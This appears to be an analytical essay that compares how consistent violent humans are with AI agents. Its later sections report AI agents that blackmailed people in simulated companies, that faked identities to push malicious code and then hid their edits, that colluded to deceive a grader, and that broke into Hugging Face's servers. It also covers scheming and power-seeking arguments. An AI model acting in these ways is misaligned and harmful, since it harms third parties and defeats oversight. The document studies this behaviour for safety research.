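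Even when violence is rare, people can differ greatly in how often they commit it. If one man attacks somebody on one day in 100 and another on one day in 100,000, the first attacks people a thousand times as often. Yet both are peaceful on at least 99 percent of days, and an observer who watched them for a week would probably see no difference. Collins himself reports that in every setting where people fight, a small minority does most of the fighting. A few fighter pilots shoot down most of the enemy planes, and a few police officers account for most of the incidents in which police use force. He also cites a claim by the officer S. L. A. Marshall that only 15 to 25 percent of American frontline infantry in the Second World War did almost all the firing, though historians have questioned whether Marshall had the data to support it.

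Collins attributes this minority's effectiveness to learned skills, such as staying calm and choosing the right moment, and rejects the idea that they are simply sociopaths. He also doubts that their personalities stay constant, since most criminals stop by age 30. But a skill that few others have and that lasts for ten years is a stable difference between individuals, even if it is learned. The Swedish data are hard to explain without some such difference.

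### Streets with most of the crime

Police records show that crime is also concentrated in places. Weisburd compared eight cities by street segment, meaning both sides of a street from one intersection to the next. In the five large cities (Cincinnati, New York, Sacramento, Seattle and Tel Aviv), half of each city's recorded crime occurred on 4.2 to 6 percent of its segments. In the three small American cities, the range was 2.1 to 3.5 percent.

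These figures cover crime of many kinds, including burglary, graffiti and drunk driving, but leave out crime at intersections. Weisburd used the eight cities for which he could get data. Studies he cites report that violence is also concentrated. In Boston, less than 5 percent of street segments and intersections accounted for most of the stable pattern of gun violence between 1980 and 2008. In Minneapolis, all of one year's calls to the police about robbery came from 2.2 percent of places, and all calls about assault came from 7 percent.

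Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar, in *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration*, object that such percentages can be low partly because there are few crimes. If a city has 10,000 streets and 200 robberies, at most 2 percent of its streets can have a robbery, even if robbers choose streets at random. The Minneapolis figures are open to this objection, but Weisburd's broader figures are less so. Cincinnati had about 34,000 incidents on 13,550 segments, or 2.5 per segment. If these had been spread at random, the busiest 28 percent of segments would have had half of the crime, according to the Poisson formula, but the busiest 6 percent had half of it.

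The records give the location of each crime but not the offender, so they don't show that situations matter more than persons. A few persistent offenders who live on a street could be committing all of its robberies, and then Weisburd and Falk would be measuring the same concentration of crime. The best evidence against this is how long the pattern lasts. In Seattle, 4.5 percent of street segments accounted for half of all incidents over 14 years combined, which would be impossible if crime had moved to different streets every year. Many offenders would have given up crime or moved away in that time. Crime apparently can persist on a street even when the offenders change, perhaps because the street has a bar, a drug market or a poorly lit parking lot.

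### Reserve Police Battalion 101

Neither a criminal record nor an address on a high-crime street would have identified the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 as likely killers. The unit had about 500 German policemen from Hamburg, mostly reservists too old for the regular army. On July 13, 1942, their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them they were to round up the Jews of Józefów, a small town in occupied Poland, and shoot the women, the children and the old. He added that anyone who didn't feel up to it could step out. About a dozen men did, and the battalion shot about 1,500 people that day.

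The historian Christopher Browning reconstructed these events in *Ordinary Men* (1992), mainly from statements that former members gave to West German investigators in the 1960s. He estimates that another 10 to 20 percent of the men in the firing squads dropped out after the shooting started. Some asked for other work and went to wait at the marketplace, where trucks were picking up the victims. Their behavior changed within hours, but the massacre went on because others kept shooting.

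Over the next 16 months, the battalion took part in killing at least 83,000 Jews, or about 166 for each of its members. The men shot some of these victims themselves and forced others onto trains to the death camp at Treblinka. After the war, most of the policemen returned to ordinary lives, and only a few went to prison.

Browning thinks most of the men who killed had not wanted to beforehand. Stepping out meant leaving an unpleasant job to their comrades and looking weak in front of them. Many also deferred to authority, and Browning draws on Milgram for this point. With repetition, killing became routine. Nobody has documented a German being severely punished for refusing to shoot unarmed civilians, so fear of execution does not explain why so few refused.

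Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion and reached a different conclusion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996). He argues that the men killed because they shared a hatred of Jews that was widespread in Germany and made the killing seem right to them. On this view, few accepted Trapp's offer because few objected to the task. Goldhagen also emphasizes cruelty that served no military purpose. One officer, Lieutenant Hartwig Gnade, made women undress for searches before they were shot, and his sergeant thought he enjoyed it. Pressure from comrades can explain why a reluctant man would shoot, but not why anyone would add humiliations that nobody had ordered.

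The two historians disagree partly about how much to believe the policemen. A man under investigation had good reason to hide his hatred, because German law treats a killing from base motives as murder. Goldhagen therefore sets aside statements in which the men excuse themselves unless other evidence supports them. This is sensible, but if a historian discards most expressions of reluctance, the men who remain in the record will look willing. Browning also notes that the battalion included some policemen from Luxembourg, who had not grown up in Nazi Germany and who seem to have behaved much like the rest, although little evidence about them survives. Foreign auxiliaries who had not grown up in Germany also killed many people.

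Browning's account better explains why men who were sickened at Józefów carried on, while Goldhagen's better explains why some went beyond their orders. They can both be partly right, since the 500 men may have had different motives. The accounts have different implications for the argument from instability. If Goldhagen is right, the killers shared a lasting conviction, and their peaceful lives in Hamburg were no evidence against it. If Browning is right, many of them killed even though they had no lasting aim that required it.

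### How organizations stay steady

A battalion can be more dependable than any of its members for the same reason that Epstein's averages were more stable than single days. Suppose that each of N policemen is willing to shoot on a given day with probability p, and that each decides independently. The number of willing men will average Np, with a standard deviation of

√[Np(1 − p)]

If N is 500 and p is .8, about 400 men are willing on a typical day, and the number will seldom fall below 380 or rise above 420. The commander can plan on having several hundred willing men, even though no single policeman is predictable.

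Assigning roles allows killing to continue steadily, because one man can replace another. A month after Józefów, the battalion helped to murder some 1,700 people at Łomazy. This time, auxiliaries whom the Germans had recruited from Soviet prisoners of war were supposed to do the shooting. When they became too drunk to continue, the policemen took over. In deportations, the policemen only had to search houses, guard a square or close the doors of a train, so a man who would have refused to shoot a child could still contribute to the child's death.

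Orders preserve a goal over time. Officials and commanders maintained the plan to murder the Jews of Poland, so it did not depend on how the men felt on a particular morning. When Trapp's policemen returned to their quarters upset, they still received the next order. Ideology affects how willing people are to kill by making the killing seem legitimate. It also gives people who have never met a common idea of whom to attack, so they are likely to act toward the same goal even where their orders are vague.

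Collins describes armies in similar terms. An army trains people, supplies them, takes them to the battlefield and tries to keep them from running away. In tribal wars without such organization, a few men would charge, retreat quickly and often go home after a single casualty. Long-range weapons made organized killing even easier, because a gunner who never sees his victims feels less of the tension that makes a face-to-face attack hard.

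This steadiness can fail. Collins argues that the side whose organization breaks down first usually loses the battle, and cites Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The French army had as many tanks as the German army but lost the ability to move and retreat in good order. The calculation above also assumes that the men decide independently. If refusals spread from one man to the next, a unit could lose most of its shooters at once. The dozen who stepped out at Józefów might have led others to refuse if there had been more of them or if they had spoken first.

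Falk and colleagues cite an estimate that homicides killed half a million people worldwide in 2000, almost twice as many as wars did. But no individual murderer has had nearly as many victims as Battalion 101, a small part of the German police that had 83,000.

### Predicting who will be violent

Identifying persistently violent people early could prevent most violence if they were its only source. Psychiatrists and prison services use structured tools to identify such people. *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications in psychiatric violence risk assessment* divides the factors in these tools into stable ones, such as sex and age at first offense, and changeable ones, such as current drug use, mood and whether a patient is taking treatment. The tools therefore combine facts about the person with facts about their present circumstances.

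Seena Fazel and colleagues (2012) reviewed how well risk assessment tools had worked in 73 samples with 24,827 people. A median of 41 percent of those whom the tools for violence rated as higher risk went on to commit a violent offense, while a median of 91 percent of those rated as low risk did not. If a prison kept everyone in the higher-risk group, most of them would therefore usually be people who would not have been violent. Pistone (2012), in *A Critical Review of Research Methods*, suggests that also considering personality traits could improve predictions. Continuing uncertainty about how well the tools predict violence after patients leave secure hospitals prompted a later review, *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, by Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023).

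Researchers have mostly tested these tools on offenders and psychiatric patients, and accuracy would be much lower in the general public because violence is rarer there. If b is the share of people who will be violent, s the share of those people whom a tool flags, and c the share of peaceful people whom it correctly clears, the share of flagged people who will be violent is

sb / [sb + (1 − c)(1 − b)]

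If a tool's s and c are both .75 and it is used on former prisoners of whom a quarter will be violent, half of the people it flags will be violent. In a population where only 1 percent will be violent, 3 percent of the people it flags will be.

In the Swedish registers, 53 percent of offenders with a diagnosis of personality disorder had three or more violent convictions, compared with 26 percent of all offenders. But only about a tenth of all offenders with three or more violent convictions had the diagnosis, and some may have received it after their crimes. Previous violence is a better predictor of further violence, but it can be used only after someone has been hurt. Of the 234,383 violent convictions, 93,642 (40 percent) were a person's first, so no rule based on earlier violent convictions could have prevented them.

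Falk and colleagues calculate that ending every violent career after the third conviction would have prevented 53 percent of all violent convictions. This is too high because it includes the first three convictions of people who had four or more, which would still have happened. Counting only the fourth and later convictions gives 75,142, or 32 percent, which is still a large share for a small group of people.

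### Changing the situation

An alternative is to make violence less likely in the places where it usually happens, which doesn't require knowing who would commit it. Police forces have tried this through hot-spots policing, which sends extra patrols to the streets with the most crime. Researchers can test it by randomly choosing which of those streets get the extra patrols. In a summary on George Mason University's *Research Focus* page, Weisburd writes that field experiments have provided strong evidence that hot-spots policing can reduce crime without pushing it into nearby areas. He helped develop the approach, so his assessment is not independent.

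Two trials estimated the size of the effect. Lawrence Sherman and Weisburd (1995) increased patrols at 55 of 110 hot spots in Minneapolis, and calls to the police about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent relative to the other 55. In Philadelphia, officers patrolled 60 violent areas on foot in the summer of 2009. Jerry Ratcliffe and colleagues (2011) found that violent crime there was 23 percent lower than in comparable areas without the patrols. They estimated that some violent crime had moved to surrounding streets, but that the patrols had still prevented 53 violent crimes overall.

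The patrol trials suggest that at least some people who would have robbed or attacked somebody on a patrolled street did not do so elsewhere. If violence came entirely from fixed dispositions, patrols would only move the crime to other places. The trials cannot prove that any particular person held back, since patrols also arrest people, and an arrest removes the offender rather than changing the situation. The reductions were also modest, and most of the crime on the treated streets still happened.

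Collins proposes other changes that follow from his theory, such as teaching police officers to expect a surge of aggression at the end of a chase. This idea is reasonable but needs trials like those in Minneapolis and Philadelphia.

People who intend harm can also change situations. Officials created the situation at Józefów, where the men of Battalion 101 had a commander, a task, a supply of alcohol and comrades watching. The same men had been harmless in Hamburg but killed in Poland because their behavior depended on their circumstances. Whether such dependence protects the public depends on who arranges the circumstances.

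### More consistent people

Testing whether inconsistency limited the harm would require comparing these people with others who were equally inclined to violence on average but more consistent. The answer could depend on the kind of harm, including how many steps it takes. If a crime takes ten steps and everyone is willing to take any given step half the time, someone working alone has a .5¹⁰ chance of completing it, or about one in a thousand. If instead half of the people are always willing and the other half never are, average willingness is the same, but half of the population would complete the crime.

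In this example, inconsistency strongly protects against long projects by individuals, as we would expect from the argument from instability. It doesn't protect against harm that takes a single act, because half of the people in both populations are willing at any moment. It also doesn't help much against an organization, which can give each step to somebody who is willing at the time.

However, real populations might not have the same average willingness. Most people are peaceful most of the time, so greater consistency might make them peaceful more often. If Trapp's men had behaved in Józefów as they had in Hamburg, he would have had no one to shoot for him. But a man who is consistently cruel does more damage than one who is cruel only under orders. Neither the Swedish registers nor the histories of Battalion 101 include a population that differed from others only in its consistency, so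 they cannot show whether more consistent people would have killed more or fewer.

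## Harmful actions by language model agents in tests and in use

Each man in Battalion 101 faced the situation at Józefów only once, but a developer can run the same language model thousands of times on similar tasks. A few organizations have reported how many of those runs ended in harmful acts.

### Blackmail in simulated companies

In June 2025, Anthropic published a set of experiments called "Agentic Misalignment". According to beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, a repost of Anthropic's highlights, each of 16 models worked for an imaginary company, where it had a harmless business goal and could send emails and read sensitive information. The researchers then put each model under pressure by having the company either plan to replace it with a newer version or change direction in a way that conflicted with its goal. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes Anthropic's description of an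 earlier test, in which emails implied that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair, which the model could threaten to reveal.

VentureBeat reported that leading models blackmailed someone in 65 to 96 percent of runs with both pressures at once. Anthropic found hardly any harmful behavior in runs with neither pressure. A model that blackmailed someone in nine out of ten runs under both pressures could therefore have looked harmless in ordinary office work.

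Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. Perhaps it behaved better when it expected someone to be watching, like the pupils whose teachers stayed in the room. But Anthropic sorted the runs by what the model wrote and did not assign the belief at random, so something else in the model's reasoning could have led it both to conclude that the situation was real and to blackmail.

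These rates come from an extreme situation in which the researchers made harmful acts the only way to avoid replacement or achieve the goal. Developers have also replaced the leading models of that time. The experiments still count against one step in the argument from instability, because the models got their business goals from the prompt, so a goal that lasted for a single run could be enough to produce blackmail.

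### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a test to compare two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking skill. AISI was not trying to provoke misconduct, but according to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so they did not have to break out of the test environment.

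In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the actions.

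| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

Even Mythos 5, the worst model in the exercise, took no such action in 34 of its 43 runs. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only about one time in 50. The clean records of the other five models are weaker evidence because those models averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model that took such actions in a fifth of its runs on average would still have a 13 percent chance of taking none in nine runs.

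But the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these. Most of the 19 actions also came from a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent, so counting actions overstates how often agents went wrong.

Circumstances also contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. AISI cannot yet say when the agents recognized that they were dealing with real people, so some may have believed their targets were part of the exercise.

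### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents caused a much larger incident earlier the same month. During a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI published its own technical report in August, on the same day as this investigation was published.

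1. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and intended to keep them isolated from one another.
2. On July 8, an agent that had concluded its exercise was impossible left a request for help in a software store that all the agents could reach.
3. Other agents found the request and replied. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.
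4. Within hours, agents on this message board had worked out how to produce the secret code that counts as proof of success in any exercise. But they assumed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject codes obtained this way, so they looked for ways to deceive it.
5. On July 10, an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face on the internet and shared them. The next day it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and hundreds of others joined the attack. About 700 took part in all.

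OpenAI's version of the test had no grader checking transcripts, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the codes they already had.

Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and only 25 as following a direct assignment or a division of labor. The categories overlap, and the researchers did not have time to check them in detail.

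Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, explaining, "However task impossible, peers doing it." In Milgram's experiments, most participants stopped once two other teachers refused to continue. Almost none of the agents on the board refused, and each new arrival found hundreds of others already at work.

### Which agents joined

Agents were much more likely to reach the board when their exercise was hard. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, or 22 percent. These made up 93 percent of the exercises discussed on the board, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part, but this does not show that long reasoning makes a model less scrupulous, because a longer run gives an agent more chances to find the board.

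Timing was the most important factor in whether agents already on the board joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that were active there when the attack began to spread, and more than 90 percent soon joined, some perhaps only briefly. These agents made up at least 480 of the 700 attackers, so at most a third of the board's other users took part. Many of those other users had probably stopped running before the attack or arrived too late to join.

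The two models involved may also have differed in how readily they joined the attack. About 95 percent of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which supplied 122 of the 1,196 transcripts from agents that used the board. Roughly 60 percent of the research model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 30 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's, based on these rounded figures. Differences in the agents' exercises or budgets could explain some of this gap.

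Few agents held back on ethical grounds. One judged the activity malicious and did not take part. Another would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but went on using its credentials. A third suggested to the board a polite email asking the owner of a private dataset for access. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and nobody sent it. The name on the veto differs only by a capital letter from that of the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials. If it was the same agent, it objected to an unwanted email but not to breaking into a company's servers. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

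After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks systems outside its task in ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software of a commercial product. A model that attacked such systems in 60 percent of research runs would then do so in less than 1 percent. OpenAI has an interest in this result, and outside researchers have not yet confirmed it. If the result is right, the model's ordinary behavior in a product would have given little warning of what it did in the test.

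### What lasted beyond a single run

The attackers' stated aim was to pass a test that would be over in days. While trying to pass it, they collected credentials and took control of computers. Of the 100 agents in the motive analysis, 66 showed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure. Bostrom's argument predicts this, because access to more computers is useful for many goals. The argument applies even if the goal lasts no longer than the run.

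The work outlasted individual agents because the board preserved their notes. The agent that founded it passed its findings to a new agent with the same exercise and a much larger budget. The new agent then assigned work to hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments originating with this coordinator. The coordinator had the role that officers had in Battalion 101, although no human had appointed it.

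On July 19, agents running on another unreleased OpenAI model found access keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator rights over the software store. They were able to continue where the earlier agents had stopped without remembering those agents or sharing a plan with them.

The model's parameters may also have carried over a tendency from training to probe forbidden parts of the environment. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that such attempts became more frequent as training went on. Training had sometimes rewarded them because they led to correct answers. A tendency of this kind is present every time the agent runs, but an observer can see it only when the agent meets an obstacle.

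The agents did not consistently protect their own existence. Some tested risky techniques on themselves so that others could learn from the result, and several crashed their own runs. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated to end its run for an experiment, then reasoned that its chance of passing was probably already gone and that the sacrifice was rational. This fits Bostrom's view that survival is a means to a goal, since an agent that expects to fail has little reason to continue, particularly if it wants the others to succeed.

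Neither incident required agents to behave alike. One agent's discovery was enough to get into Hugging Face's servers, and the rest of the attack needed only a few hundred willing agents out of tens of thousands, though some of them had to keep running. Early on July 12, many agents stopped at the same moment for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine, and by then all eleven of the most important coordinators had stopped. Activity on the board fell sharply before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

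### Limits of the evidence

A rate from a test designed or likely to provoke misconduct does not reveal how often a model will do harm in use. If q_c is the share of runs that take place in circumstance c, and p_c is the rate of harmful acts in that circumstance, the overall rate is

r = Σ q_c p_c

Anthropic's experiments estimated p_c for a few circumstances chosen because they might lead to harm. If an agent blackmails people 96 percent of the time in a situation that arises once in a million runs, that situation adds about one case per million runs to the total. A 3 percent rate in a situation that arises every day would matter far more. Nobody has published good estimates of q_c for such situations, but impossible tasks may be quite common. In May, two months before the break-in, OpenAI's agents had already begun leaving each other messages when a training task depended on a file they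 could not get.

Incidents have the opposite problem, because people investigate them only after something has gone wrong, and quieter misconduct could easily go unrecorded. AISI noticed what its agents were doing when one of them set off an alarm by sending data through an anonymity network. OpenAI's security staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym agents and their message board on June 27, but decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

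Even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate without a count of comparable runs. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which leading companies' agents defied their users, escaped from a test environment or made up results. Those cases could come from ten thousand runs or a hundred million. For the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI withheld some figures as proprietary, so it is unclear what fraction of each model's agents reached the board. AISI's report is unusual in giving the number of runs in which nothing happened.

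The agents' motives are less certain than their actions. An agent's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it. Wijk and colleagues had far too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The researchers found no case of it lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

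## What the analogy shows and where it fails

The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack record what the agents did, but readers have to infer what the agents were after. People who write about future systems face the same difficulty and disagree about how steadily those systems will pursue goals, with both sides citing humans as evidence. Some expect AI systems to become less single-minded as they become more capable, and therefore to fail mostly by accident. Others expect developers to train steadier goals into them, because customers want agents that finish long jobs.

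### The case for erratic systems

The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) noticed that people who fear misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended) usually assume that a very intelligent system will pursue one goal very consistently. He doubted this because humans are apparently the smartest creatures, yet they change their objectives and sabotage their own plans. Language models also behaved oddly, and he thought their lapses depended on small details of wording or on chance and hardly ever served a clear goal. He proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, and called this the "hot mess theory of intelligence".

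To test it, he recruited 14 scientists he knew. One group listed 60 entities, including machine learning models, animals, famous people and institutions. A second group ranked all 60 by intelligence, and a third ranked them by coherence, or how well a single fixed set of goals explains what the entity does. Among living creatures, among organizations and among models, the entities ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent.

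These are opinions from a small circle, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein also notes that a clever animal may look incoherent only because people don't understand its plans, so a crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone and still rank lower. More importantly, he concedes that a less coherent agent can be more effective. He treats effective capability as roughly total capability multiplied by the share that the agent applies coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while the coherent share falls from 60 to 20 percent, effective capability still rises from 6 to 20.

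Sohl-Dickstein expects incoherent systems to cause something like industrial accidents. He also thinks they will surprise people less than a coherent system with the wrong goal, which might cooperate with its developers until its goal conflicts with theirs. Developers, he argues, will see incoherence at every stage. His argument holds for random lapses, which show up when a tester repeats a prompt, but lapses that depend on context are harder to find. For example, DeepSeek-V3 refused the final shock in all 30 runs of the obedience experiment until the researchers deleted its earlier comments.

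Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and others replaced the opinions with measurements. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split models' errors into a steady part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is variance divided by mean squared error. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that answers 13 four times has an error of 9, all from bias. A model that answers 7, 7, 13 and 13 is right on average and also has an error of 9, but all from variance. If a model answers 11, 11, 15 and 15, its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 4, so its error-incoherence is 4/13, or 31 percent.

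Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, generally at least 30 times per question. Randomness accounted for a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Hard questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much more random. The researchers call the link between long tasks and random errors their most robust finding. Model size had no consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were just as random or more so.

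The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a ratio reveals little about danger. A model with a variance of .001 and a much smaller bias would hardly ever go wrong, yet it would count as almost completely incoherent. The critic also notes that Gemma 3 models made more consistent errors as they got larger in four of five groups of questions. In a reply, one of the paper's researchers accepted some of the criticism and said "cross-sample error-consistency" was a better name for what they had measured.

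That name leaves out a case that matters for the argument from instability. An agent might adopt a different wrong aim in every run and pursue each one steadily until the run ends. Variance between runs would then be high, although the agent had a goal in every run. The measure also covers only errors on tasks with a known right answer. A model that finishes 98 percent of its tasks and fails at random on the rest is still pursuing the assigned goal quite reliably. The models date from 2025, and developers have since replaced them.

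Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, raises a different doubt, about what "goal-directed" means. One extreme is an agent that always does whatever best serves a fixed ranking of outcomes. Such an agent has a reason to control anything that could help it. But a system can also make an outcome more likely without seeking every opportunity to do so. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It might keep a house tidy for years without ever searching for a new way to do so, and nothing in it would push it to become more consistent. She suspects that customers may prefer something closer to this robot, as many employers prefer people who follow rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

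According to a standard argument, inconsistent agents will make themselves more consistent. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a little for each exchange and end up with the fruit she started with, so she has a reason to fix her preferences. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that this pressure exists. In a later essay, she describes an agent with circular preferences that changes how much it values one fruit and ends up with preferences that are just as circular. She also asks how strong the pressure is and how much goal-directedness a disaster would require. Nobody has measured either, so her doubts weaken the confident prediction of single-minded AI without making the opposite likely.

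### The case for steadier goals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out the conditions an AI system would have to meet before it sought power in the way people fear. They can be simplified to seven.

1. It can make plans and choose between them.
2. Its planning actually drives its behavior.
3. It is consistent enough to carry out a plan instead of abandoning it for other priorities.
4. It considers seeking power among its options.
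5. It cares about some outcome in the world.
6. It cares over a long enough period to gain power and use it.
7. All things considered, seeking power suits it better than its best alternative.

With the third condition, Carlsmith concedes part of the argument from instability, since an agent that keeps dropping its plans will not accomplish much. But he expects the first six conditions, or something close to them, to hold by default. Companies want systems that can run an experiment, complete a week-long programming project or manage a business, and a system that loses track of its purpose can't do this work. He is less sure about the sixth, because many useful jobs are short. An agent with ten minutes to finish some code may not have time to break into other computers, even if doing so would help. He considers the seventh an open question.

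Models have become better at long tasks. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length rose from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The increase counts against the idea that capable models are too erratic for long projects. It is still compatible with Hägele and colleagues' results, because a model can fail less often overall while its remaining failures become more random. However, the models were assigned these tasks, so finishing them is evidence that a model can hold on to a goal it has been given. It does not show whether a model has goals of its own, or keeps any of them from one run to the next.

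Carlsmith also draws the comparison with people in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, which contrasts a mind that has a clear goal and a separate capacity for pursuing it with a mind whose impulses, habits, skills and desires are tangled together. Humans seem closer to the second kind. A person may not want a cookie until she passes the jar, and then take one without deciding to. Carlsmith considers this kind of mess quite compatible with worries about power-seeking: "witness, for example, humans." Grace, despite her doubts, similarly thinks people are close enough to the ideal of a consistent maximizer "to be alarming", though they may not be very close to it.

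Sohl-Dickstein and Carlsmith can both be right about people. Humans are inconsistent, as Sohl-Dickstein says, but some have still acquired enormous power. In these passages both writers rely on general knowledge of human beings rather than the person–situation debate. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* uses the debate as inspiration for its experiment and takes no side in it.

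Mess may still protect against what Carlsmith calls scheming, in which a model behaves well in training only as a strategy for gaining power later. He compares two workers on a factory farm. Fred enjoys the work, while Bob loves animals and works there only to donate his wages to animal charities. Bob will probably do the job worse, because his pity keeps interfering. A model whose values are mixed up with its skills might likewise find it hard to fake a whole character. But this protection is limited, since, as Carlsmith notes, spies can work for governments they despise.

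The analogy depends on language models having something in common with people. TIME (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that human-like behavior "appears to be the default" in its models and that it would not know how to train an assistant that lacked this behavior. In one challenge the magazine describes, Gemini wrote in its private log that two competing models were "smug bastards" and that it would "get them", then congratulated them in public. This resembles a person hiding resentment behind politeness. But a model trained on human writing could produce such a log because it fits the kind of character the model is playing, so similar behavior doesn't establish that the causes are the same.

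### Less dangerous than what?

Suppose three agents each get 1,000 opportunities to do harm. A reliably malicious agent does harm every time, a reliably decent one never does, and an inconsistent one that does harm a tenth of the time does so about 100 times. The inconsistent agent is safer than the first and more dangerous than the second, so whether inconsistency makes it "less dangerous" depends on which of them it would otherwise have been.

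Consistency makes an agent more dependable in whatever it already tends to do. Zare (2026) points out in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that a system could have all the structure that makes a stable character possible and still organize itself around indefensible ends. Buyers may want that structure anyway. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) argues that a social policy institution that acquires an agent advertised as utilitarian will expect it to be utilitarian in a wide range of situations. If developers respond to such demands, they will remove some inconsistency, but whether this makes their models safer depends on the character that remains.

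The reply that appeals to humans has the same gap. People have been both changeable and dangerous, which refutes the claim that a changeable agent must be harmless. But this alone doesn't show what effect changeability had on how dangerous they were.

Testing complicates the order of the three agents. Suppose a company tries each agent 20 times and rejects any that does harm. It will catch the malicious agent on the first trial, unless that agent recognizes the test. An agent that does harm in 1 percent of runs has an 82 percent chance (.99²⁰) of passing all 20 trials. If the company then runs it a million times, it will do harm about 10,000 times. With a crude test like this, an agent that occasionally does harm may cause more damage than one that always does, because the company rejects the second before using it.

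### Acts and goals

The argument from instability moves from varied behavior to the absence of a lasting goal. One can write the choice of an agent with a fixed goal G as

a*(x) = the act a that maximizes P(G | a, x)

where x is the context. G stays the same throughout, but the best act changes whenever the context does. Suppose that an agent wants more computing power. At one company it might ask politely because the managers usually say yes. At another it might offer to pay, and at a third it might break in because nobody is watching. Someone who scored these acts for honesty would call the agent inconsistent.

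Zhang and colleagues take a similar idea from Gordon Allport, a psychologist who wrote about traits in the 1930s. He held that different acts can express the same tendency, and he called this functional equivalence. An agreeable person may comfort somebody in one situation and offer a compromise in another. The same act can also serve different purposes.

Even when an agent's behavior varies randomly in identical circumstances, the agent may still have a steady goal. A chess player who blunders differently in every game still wants to win. Sometimes a steady goal even requires randomness. A soccer player who always shoots penalty kicks to the left will soon face goalkeepers who dive that way, so he does better to vary his shots unpredictably. Randomness is evidence against a goal mainly when it makes the agent do worse at everything it could plausibly want, and even then the agent may only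 lack skill.

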